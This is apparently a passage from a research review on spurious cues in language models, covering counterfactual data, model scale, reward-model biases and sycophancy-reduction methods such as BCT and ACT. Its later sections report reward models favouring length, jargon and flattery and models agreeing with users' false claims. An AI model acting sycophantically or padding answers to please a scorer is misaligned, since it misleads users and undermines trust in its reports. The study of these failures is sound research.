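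*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested Gemma and Llama models on prompts with misleading examples and found that they often answered every example before the actual question. A program that read the first line of the output therefore scored the answer to the wrong question. Reading the answer from the right place lowered the original Gemma model's average over a set of held-out cues from 0.596 to 0.546.

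Asking LLaMA2 13B and GPT-4 to reason step by step made them more accurate on some HANS items and less accurate on others. With no examples in the prompt, LLaMA2's accuracy on the hard grammatical-unit items rose from 0.8% to 41.7%, an improvement that Yuan and colleagues highlight. But its accuracy on the easy items of the same type fell from 95.9% to 53.9%, so its accuracy across both groups went from 48.4% to 47.8%. The model answered "entailment" less often but got no better at telling the items apart. GPT-4 gained 14 points on the hard grammatical-unit items and lost 12 on the hard unbroken-stretch ones, and its overall HANS score did not change.

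Reasoning brought real improvements in other tests. With examples in the prompt, it raised the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model's overall HANS score from 51.3% to 64.0%, and its MNLI score from 57.8% to 70.9%. For GPT-4, also with examples, it reduced the accuracy drop caused by the negated phrase from 34.2 points to 15.7, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs barely changed. The GPT-4 result is the best evidence in Shortcut Suite that reasoning reduces reliance on a cue, because neither higher overall accuracy nor a different default answer would easily explain it.

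### Larger models after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning tests more directly whether size makes CAD redundant, because the model is trained on the dataset containing the cue. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters on common datasets, without CAD. For each challenge set, they reported the highest score among sufficiently accurate models. On the human-edited film reviews, this was 94.5%, only 2.1 points below the same model's score on ordinary reviews. Experts scored about as well on similar edits, so there is little left for CAD to improve.

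The best score on the human-edited SNLI pairs was 82.9%, 9.2 points below the ordinary score. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, BERT trained on all of SNLI scored 64.3% on the revised pairs. The two test sets may not match exactly, since Gupta and colleagues don't say whether theirs includes the unedited pairs, but that could explain only part of the 18.6-point difference. Stronger models fine-tuned on ordinary data have therefore closed much, but not all, of the gap on inference without training on edited pairs.

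Models made less progress on other cues in the same experiments. The best score was 98.9% on the part of HANS with the broadest overlap pattern, but 70.3% and 71.2% on the other two parts. On PAWS, where word swaps change the meaning of a question, the best score was 50.9%. Each figure is the best score among many models, so a typical model would do worse.

Within each family, larger models tend to do better, but not consistently. On simple tests of whether two questions are duplicates, covering basics such as synonyms, negation and word order, the T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters did better than the smaller ones. However, accuracy levelled off well below 100%, and on several individual tests it fell by at least 10% from one model size to the next. LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters did no better than T5.

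Gupta and colleagues also prompted the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 with eight examples from each dataset. Its consistency on contrast sets was much lower than its accuracy on the original test items. Compared with Gardner and colleagues' 2020 results, consistency was much higher on film reviews but not on BoolQ, even though that accuracy improved on nearly all the tasks. Step-by-step reasoning did not raise consistency on any dataset.

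Better training data may reduce reliance on spurious cues more than a larger model does. T5 with 11 billion parameters was fine-tuned on WANLI, a more carefully constructed inference dataset, and scored 78.3% on WANLI's own test set. Its accuracy was little or no lower on HANS and the edited SNLI pairs, but a large drop is easier to avoid when the starting score is that low.

#### Planted cues in Llama models

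In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared different kinds of cues by planting them in the training data. In one experiment with Yelp restaurant reviews, they inserted "honestly" into every five-star review, 75% of four-star reviews and so on down to none of the one-star reviews. In another, they added a sentence naming either a country or a city where the reviewer wrote the review, with countries more common at high ratings. They also had a Llama model rewrite the texts in formal or casual language, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. They used two test sets, one that kept the planted pattern and one that reversed it.

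The table shows the drop in macro F1, a score from 0 to 100 that weights each label equally, from the first test set to the second. The first four rows are for Yelp ratings and the last four are for emotions in short comments.

| Planted cue | BERT | Llama2, 7 billion | Llama2, 13 billion | Llama3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: "honestly" | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Yelp: country or city | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
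| Yelp: formal or casual | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Yelp: Shakespeare or Hemingway | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
| Emotions: "honestly" | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| Emotions: country or city | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Emotions: formal or casual | 49.1 | 35.9 | 36.7 | 31.5 |
| Emotions: Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |

Zhou and colleagues point out that the 13-billion-parameter Llama2 did worse than the 7-billion one on Yelp with style cues, and its drop was larger for every cue they planted in the Yelp reviews. On emotions, it had the smaller drop for three of the five cues, including a version of the first cue that used synonyms of "honestly". The 56-point drop is the least reliable figure in the table. It was not statistically significant, so the runs behind it must have differed widely. A comparison of two sizes with this much noise can't establish that larger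 models are worse, but it doesn't support the idea that they are reliably better.

The advantage over BERT is much clearer. BERT's drop was larger in 33 of 36 comparisons, which cover three Llama models and all 12 combinations of cue and dataset, including two with beer reviews. Some of that advantage may come from weaker fine-tuning, because a model that has learned less from the training data has also had less chance to learn the cue. On the Yelp test set with the country cue intact, the 7-billion-parameter Llama2 scored 45.9 and BERT scored 65.2.

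When classifying emotions, the Llama models were almost unaffected by the country and city names, which had badly hurt BERT's performance, but each style cue still lowered their scores by more than 30 points. Part of this drop may reflect a real change in meaning, because rewriting an excited comment in formal prose may make it less excited.

### Word frequency and sentence templates

Since 2025, researchers have found that models rely on cues the original CAD papers never considered. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, studied verb frequency. In several inference datasets, the verb in an entailed hypothesis tends to be more common than the verb in the premise. They split the Levy/Holt dataset, whose sentences each have one verb and two names, into pairs that follow this pattern and pairs that reverse it. They then fine-tuned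 the models on logically valid inferences between untrue statements, which they also call counterfactual. The table shows AUC, the same ranking score as AUROC, with guessing at 50.

| Model | Before: follows pattern | Before: reverses it | After: follows pattern | After: reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
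| LLaMA-3, 8 billion | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| LLaMA-3, 70 billion | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the smaller LLaMA-3 scored 12.3 points higher on pairs that follow the frequency pattern than on pairs that don't, and the larger scored 13.7 points higher. The larger model did better on both kinds of pair, but not because it ignored frequency. Fine-tuning then improved scores almost entirely on pairs that follow the pattern, which widened the gap to between 18.6 and 24.8 points for the three smaller models and to 15.6 for the largest.

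The reason is in the training data, where the verbs in entailed examples had an average frequency of 209 in hypotheses and 36 in premises, on the researchers' scale, compared with 73 and 69 in MNLI. The dataset did not balance verb frequency across the labels, although using false statements may stop a model from answering from its memory of the facts.

Frequency is also partly a legitimate cue. General words are more common than specific ones, and a specific statement usually entails a more general one, as "whispered to" entails "talked to". Pairs that reverse the pattern may therefore also be harder because of their meaning, so a model that did not use frequency might still do worse on them.

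#### The form of the question

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rely on sentence templates, meaning frequent sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" have the same template. A model that answers "France" to both may be relying on the template and the name "Paris".

They first fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 21,600 facts, giving each type of fact its own template. At test time they either kept that template or used one from another type of fact. They also replaced the template's key words with synonyms, antonyms or random words, or paraphrased the whole sentence. A model that relies on the template should do well when the template is kept, even if antonyms replace its key words, and much worse when the template comes from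 another type of fact.

All three sizes behaved this way. The instruction-tuned versions scored 92% to 94% with the original wording and 90% to 93% with antonyms. With a borrowed template, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%, and the largest model scored lowest. Random words brought accuracy down to 24% or less, so the models did not accept complete nonsense. Accuracy did rise with size, from 53% to 84%, on paraphrases that stayed within the same type of fact. These results show that a 13-billion-parameter model will learn a cue that has no exceptions in its training data, as the evidence on minority examples would predict. They don't show how often real training data contain such a cue.

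For models that had already been released, Shaib and colleagues used prompt templates from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction data. They could not see which templates had been paired with which texts in a model's training, so they treated a template as familiar for a given text if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as unfamiliar if it answered wrongly. They then compared the two groups after replacing words with synonyms. The table gives the share of correct answers on tweets labelled for sentiment and on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations.

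| Model | Sentiment, familiar | Sentiment, unfamiliar | e-SNLI, familiar | e-SNLI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Of the models in the table, only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on FlanV2. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they can't confirm that either model trained on it. They interpret Llama 4's flat scores as a sign of memorization.

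The definition of "unfamiliar" is a more serious problem because it selects prompts that the model had just failed on. Such prompts will often fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whether or not the model ever saw the template, so any model that is sensitive to wording would show a gap. The test sets also seem small, since all of Llama 4's scores on familiar sentiment prompts are multiples of one sixth. The fine-tuning experiment is good evidence that models can learn this cue. The GPT-4o results show that the model is sensitive to how a question is worded, but they hardly show that templates are the reason.

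### Reasoning models

Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Shaib and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The closest evidence is from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether longer reasoning can make answers worse. It covered nine reasoning models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1.

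In one task, models read that you have two things, such as an apple and an orange, and must answer how many fruits you have. Up to five irrelevant sentences about probabilities separate the statement from the question. All the models were almost always right when they reasoned little or not at all. When Gema and colleagues asked for progressively longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, while o3's remained stable. When irrelevant computer code replaced the probabilities, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% and o3's improved.

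The researchers also let the models choose how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, about 70% of DeepSeek R1's shortest answers were right, compared with about 30% of its longest. Accuracy did not drop this way when the researchers set the reasoning length, so long reasoning may not have caused the drop. Instead, models might write more after they have already gone wrong.

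Distractors of this kind don't point to a particular answer, so they are not spurious cues in the usual sense. A closer case is a task in which the models had to predict grades from several features, only some of them useful. With more reasoning, some models moved away from sensible initial guesses and gave weight to features that sounded plausible but did not predict the grade. When the prompt contained solved examples, prediction error for eight of the nine models stayed flat as reasoning grew longer. In this task, a few examples largely corrected a false association that the models had brought with them.

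The clearest case of a cue learned in pretraining came from a version of the counting task worded like a famous paradox. Gema and colleagues suspected that the familiar wording led models to treat a trivial question as a hard one. Consistent with this, when they controlled the length of o3's reasoning, the model did better with more distractors, which made the paradox harder to recognize.

One result from Cheng and colleagues points weakly in the other direction. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning had a frequency gap of 8.5 points, compared with 12.3 for the ordinary LLaMA-3 of the same size. But its gap was 18.6 points after fine-tuning, so any protection from the reasoning data did not last.

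### Whether cues disappear with scale or give way to others

These results only partly support the interpretation that scale removes the old cues. The results for the edited film reviews, GPT-4's score on HANS and the planted country and city names fit it well. But GPT-4 lost 31 points from an irrelevant negation, one of the oldest cues in SNLI, and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 did worse than the 8-billion one on two of the three kinds of HANS item where the shortcut fails. The frequency gap is mixed evidence. Before fine-tuning it was no smaller in the larger LLaMA-3, but after fine-tuning it was 15.6 points, compared with 22.7 in the smaller one.

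Alternatively, old cues may fade while others take their place. Reliance on verb frequency, paradox wording and sentence templates seems to fit this explanation. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports another result that seems to fit, that language models fall back on familiar associations between words when arithmetic uses unfamiliar symbols. But these cues are replacements only if smaller models did not use them, and almost nobody has checked. Researchers did check writing style, and BERT usually relied on it more than the Llama models did, so style looks like an old cue that fades slowly. Researchers may keep finding new cues in large models simply because they have started to look for subtler ones.

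These results best fit the explanation that models stop relying on a spurious cue sooner when they can easily find the answer without it. A large model can easily recognize the opinion in a film review, so the word "horror" has little effect on its prediction. Judging whether one clause entails another inside it is harder, and even strong models still rely on word overlap for that. This would also explain why the same irrelevant negation hardly affected GPT-4 on sentiment but hurt its performance so much on inference. However, this explanation is inferred from separate experiments, and no single study has varied task difficulty and model size together while changing only the cue.

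The newest frontier models in these studies, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Llama 4 Maverick, date from spring 2025, and none of their successors has results on any of these tests. Opus 4 and o3 were themselves tested only on distractors, grades and paradoxes. For HANS and the appended negations, the strongest model with published scores in these studies is GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

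## Where counterfactual training is still used on large models: preferences and agreement with the user

Some of the cues that affect instruction-tuned models come from training on preferences rather than from datasets such as SNLI. After a language model has learned to follow requests, developers often train it further with a reward model, a second model that reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score. To build one, they collect pairs of answers to the same request, have people or another language model choose the better one, and fit the scores to those choices. If two answers have scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, the usual formula for the probability that the first one wins is

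σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂) = 1/(1 + e^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)).

A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead means 88%. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly.

The choices don't record why an answer won. If longer answers are usually more complete, length predicts winning, and the reward model may reward length itself. A language model trained on those scores will pad its answers. Length is a spurious cue here, like "horror" in a film review. Lists, technical jargon and flattery can be spurious cues too.

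### Why a larger reward model may keep the cue

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such cues in 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a public collection of preference data. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, the annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

The researchers then tested four reward models trained on Skywork, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each of five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they had GPT-4o rewrite 100 answers to add the feature, then rewrite the results to remove it. Each test pair therefore consisted of two GPT-4o rewrites that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair. On average, the reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the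 time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models scored the version with lists higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often.

Reward models favour lists and jargon for different reasons. People like lists, so a reward model that favours them is predicting its labels correctly, and a larger one should predict them at least as well. If a developer thinks lists are overused, only different labels will help. People dislike jargon when nothing else in the answer changes, but answers with jargon won slightly more often in the training data, presumably because they were better in other ways. If so, a model that judged quality more accurately would rely less on jargon, as in the regression model discussed earlier.

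Bharadwaj and colleagues averaged their results over the four reward models, so the results don't directly show the effect of model size. But they also asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose models that are probably much larger, to choose between the same answers. These models chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it less often than people did.

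### Changing the label or keeping it

The original CAD edits change an example's label while leaving spurious cues in place. Most counterfactual training of large models now uses edits that change only the cue and keep the label. Training on these edits directly penalizes reliance on the cue, but researchers have to identify the cue beforehand, and the edits don't teach the model what makes a label correct.

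The main exception is Crome, a method for training reward models designed so that nobody has to list the spurious cues. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present it in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They started from UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the edits.

Gemini first lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then improves one attribute of a weaker answer or worsens one attribute of a stronger answer. Each rewritten answer forms a new pair with its original, and the better of the two gets the winning label. These edits are label-changing because they alter the answer's quality, and they should leave its other features unchanged.

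These edits can't keep everything else fixed. A clearer answer may also be longer, and then longer answers are still preferred more often. Crome therefore also pairs both answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Two answers about exercise, for example, are equally useless to someone who asked about mortgages, even if one is longer and has bullet points. The answers are the same as before, but neither is now preferred for its length or formatting. The revised premises in the human-edited inference data worked in a similar way.

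If *d* is the difference between the two scores, a tied pair adds

−½[log σ(*d*) + log σ(−*d*)]

to the training loss, which is lowest when *d* is zero. (The published formula has an extra minus sign, which would reward a large difference.) Suppose each pair appears once with its own question and once, as a tie, with an unrelated one. A reward model that ignored the question would have to give both the same *d*. Its total loss would be lowest when it gave the winner a probability of 75%, whereas without the tie it could go on improving towards 100%. The tied pairs thus limit how much a reward model can gain from features of the answers alone, but they don't reduce it to nothing.

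Crome finally discards the added pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and with confidence.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that the error in the learned weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that changing a good attribute never changes a spurious one, so it doesn't cover cases where making an answer clearer also makes it longer. Such cases are one reason for the tied pairs.

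#### Gains by model size

The main test was RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model must rank a better answer above a worse one. Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons designed to make the model discount whatever doesn't depend on the question. They trained two kinds of reward model, one that reads both answers together and one that scores each separately. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are calculated from the first and third.

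| Base model | Reads answers | Ordinary | RRM | Crome | Gain over ordinary | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | together | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 | +16.9 | 37% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | together | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | +6.6 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | together | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 | +5.0 | 23% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | separately | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | +6.9 | 20% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | separately | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | +6.3 | 30% |
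| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | separately | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | +8.1 | 30% |

These results do not suggest that the larger Gemma model benefits less from Crome. When the models read both answers together, the gain is 16.9 points for the smaller model and 6.6 for the larger, but the smaller model started close to chance, and Crome removed about the same share of errors from both. When the models score each answer separately, the gain is nearly the same at both sizes, and Crome removes a greater share of the larger model's errors. However, two sizes of one family are a small sample, and 9 billion parameters is not large by current standards.

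RewardBench does not target any particular cue, so Crome's gains on it are not limited to the cues addressed in training, but they are also weak evidence about spurious cues. The largest improvements over RRM, of 6.5 to 12.4 points, were on safety questions. On ordinary chat, Crome did slightly worse than RRM in five of the six comparisons. Training could have produced this pattern by teaching the models to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, without making them less sensitive to length or style.

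A better test is reWordBench, which changes RewardBench items in 23 ways that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text or code. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma reading both answers together, Crome was more accurate than the baselines on 21 of the 23. But much of that lead comes from its higher accuracy on the unmodified items. Crome lost 19.8% of its RewardBench accuracy on reWordBench and RRM lost 21.5%, so Crome was only a little more robust in relative terms.

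The ablations give stronger support to the tied pairs. Srivastava and colleagues trained one version on the improved and degraded answers alone, and it did worse than every version that also had ties. They also tried making ties by paraphrasing an answer, or by rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content but not its style. Ties made with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, and ties made by matching content worked best on reWordBench. Invariance training therefore improved on label-changing edits alone, even though those edits were meant to isolate the features that matter.

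Part of the gain depends on which model writes the edits. When the weaker Gemma 3 27B replaced Gemini, the 9-billion-parameter reward model scored 85.2% with Crome and 82.5% with RRM, and Crome's lead fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the editing model's knowledge. That is reasonable, but the drop suggests that this knowledge matters too, as it does with machine-written edits for classifiers. A baseline with an equal number of ordinary answers written and ranked by Gemini would separate the effect of the method from that of Gemini's knowledge.

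The reward models also picked the best of several answers written by a Gemma model. When they chose from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's in 45.5% of cases and RRM's in 22.0%, and called the rest ties. GPT-4's preferences are doubtful evidence, given what Bharadwaj and colleagues found about language models as judges. Crome's choices were also consistently better than the baselines' on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with definite answers.

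### Adding the cue to the losing answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on the reward models they had tested. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature in question, asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and kept the original label. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and fine-tuned the reward models on them.

Averaged over the five features, the gap between how often the models preferred the version with the feature and how often people did fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models' disagreement with people on individual pairs fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The table gives the changes for each feature in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

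| Feature | Preference for the version with the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The models' preference for every feature fell, but their agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the models had previously favored lists about as much as people did and flattery less than people did.

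The design of the data makes overcorrection likely. The added feature always appears in the rejected answer, whereas CAD balances a cue across the labels. For length, flattery and vagueness, the fine-tuning data also contained no ordinary pairs to offset this imbalance. A model can fit such data by learning the opposite shortcut, treating the feature as a sign of a bad answer. This may do no harm if it only cancels an existing preference of similar strength, but the right number of edits then depends on how strong that preference was.

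The tests also closely resemble the training data, because they cover only the features that the edits targeted and GPT-4o wrote the training and test versions from the same instructions. The study doesn't include a comparison with models fine-tuned on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so training on the edits did little damage elsewhere but brought no general improvement. Fine-tuning on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the models' preference for all three and lowered the average RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

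### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, in which a model gives whatever answer the user seems to favour, is closely related to flattery but easier to test. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, measured it in Google's PaLM models by asking for opinions on politics, philosophy and language research after a user had stated a view. The questions had no correct answer, so a larger model could not do better by knowing more. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter PaLM to the 62-billion one, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised agreement by 26.0% in the smallest model.

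These models weren't trained on human preferences, so preference labels can't be the only source of sycophancy. Wei and colleagues suggest that instruction data rarely separate a user's opinions from their instructions, and that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the opinion.

They also gave the instruction-tuned models absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them when the prompt contained no opinion, but the models tended to agree with a sum when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with it.

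To counter this, Wei and colleagues turned examples from 17 public datasets into claims such as "'this movie is great' is positive sentiment". Before each claim, they put an invented user's opinion that agreed or disagreed with it. The correct answer depended only on the claim, so the opinion could not predict it. This method also keeps the label, but unlike the edits to losing answers, it leaves the cue balanced.

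The researchers removed every claim that a model had misclassified when no opinion was present. If a model can't correctly classify a claim as true or false, it can't learn from that claim that the opinion is irrelevant, because both the claim and the opinion look unrelated to the answer. On the sums, the 62-billion-parameter model was almost always right with this filter and behaved erratically without it.

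After training on these data mixed with instruction data, the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with users' opinions 8.8% less often, and two versions with 62 billion parameters did so 4.7% and 10.0% less often, so the reduction did not shrink steadily with size. On the sums, the larger models became nearly perfect whether or not the user agreed with the false claim, while the smallest began to accept every false sum. Only models that could judge the claims benefited, much as CAD failed to help a Bi-LSTM that had not learned inference.

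The tests used political questions and arithmetic, neither of which appeared in the added data. But the cue was still an opinion in the user's introduction, in almost the same words as in training. Wei and colleagues thus showed that the effect carries over to new questions. They did not show whether it carries over to other ways of expressing an opinion.

### The same answer with and without the cue

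Later researchers stopped using correct labels. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a question with no cue, then learns to give the same answer when the prompt includes a cue such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" A variant, activation consistency training (ACT), instead trains the model to bring its internal activations on the prompt with the cue closer to those on the prompt without it. Both methods train the model to keep the answer it gives without the cue, whether that answer is right or wrong.

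In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to five Google models, which makes theirs the best available test of whether the gain shrinks as models get stronger. They trained the models on three sets of questions and tested them on a fourth, MMLU, with a user who suggested a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models avoided that answer before and after BCT.

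| Model | Before | After BCT | Gain | Estimated share of the user's influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 48.9 | 61.7 | 12.8 | 34% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 70.4 | 80.0 | 9.6 | 44% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 62.1 | 74.0 | 11.9 | 45% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 67.8 | 79.5 | 11.7 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 3.2 | 30% |

The last column allows for the suggested answers a model would pick by mistake even if it ignored the user. If the model's errors on these four-option questions were spread evenly, it would pick the suggested answer on a third of the questions it gets wrong without the cue. For the smallest Gemma, this puts the best achievable score at 87%. Irpan and colleagues reached 86% with that model by overwriting its internal values with those from the prompt without the cue, so the estimate seems about right.

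Larger models were less sycophantic in both Gemma families, the opposite of the trend in PaLM. But the tasks differ, since knowing the right answer helps on MMLU and can't help with a political opinion. ACT's gain in points was somewhat smaller for the larger Gemma 2 and about the same for the larger Gemma 3, while the share of the user's influence it removed did not fall with size in either family. That share was lowest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where ACT gained only 0.7 points. Google has not said how large that model is, and it differs from the others in more than size.

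Fixed training data harmed the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers written by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic. With BCT, which uses the model's own answers, accuracy was 89.1%. A strong model can therefore lose more from lower-quality training answers than it gains from learning to ignore the cue, which is a reason to train it on answers it generates itself.

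Consistency training only works if the model's own answers are good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on maths problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too. Consistency training then raised the rate of wrong confirmations by an average of 10.0 points with BCT and 18.8 with ACT. It lowered the rate in 7 of 20 runs with BCT and 2 of 20 with ACT. Africa and Mani point out that Irpan and colleagues started from models whose answers without the cue were usually sound, whereas these models were already sycophantic without it.

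They also tried an older kind of cue. In their training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have certain ratings, and the test data reversed the pattern. BCT reduced the resulting errors in 14 of 20 runs, by 13.2 points on average. ACT reduced them in only 6 runs and raised them by 9.5 points on average. Neither count clearly differs from an even split.

#### Correct hints and hints in other places

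Irpan and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, of the type they had trained on. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* tested correct suggestions as well, on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with BCT, ACT and two related methods. All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often. But correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, even on the same questions, so users who are right also find it harder to change the model's answer.

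Most of the improvement also depended on the position of the suggestion, which always came before the question in training. When it came at the end of the prompt, ACT prevented less than a tenth of the cases in which each model followed a wrong suggestion. Varying the position in training made BCT work for suggestions at the end as well, but on Llama it halved the benefit for suggestions at the start. The methods transferred less well to other types of cue, such as misleading worked examples, and BCT barely affected these on Llama.

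As a control close to a size-matched baseline, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same target answers and instruction data as BCT, but left the suggestions out of the prompts. On Gemma, this produced two thirds of BCT's reduction for the trained cue. On Llama, it made the models follow suggestions more. So at least for Gemma, most of the measured gain did not require showing the model the cue.

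Training weakened the effect of suggestions on the models' answers, but a few attention heads still carried the suggestion to the answer. When the researchers reset those heads to the values they have without a suggestion, 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by suggestions disappeared. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

The researchers also changed BCT's targets to depend on whether a suggestion was right. This mostly weakened BCT's overall effect, and the models still did not learn to follow correct suggestions more than wrong ones. The researchers contrast this result with *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on prompts whose suggestions were right half the time and rewarded only correct answers. Models trained that way kept their performance when the suggestion was right. That approach is closer to CAD than consistency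 training is, because consistency training rewards a model for ignoring the cue even when the cue is right.
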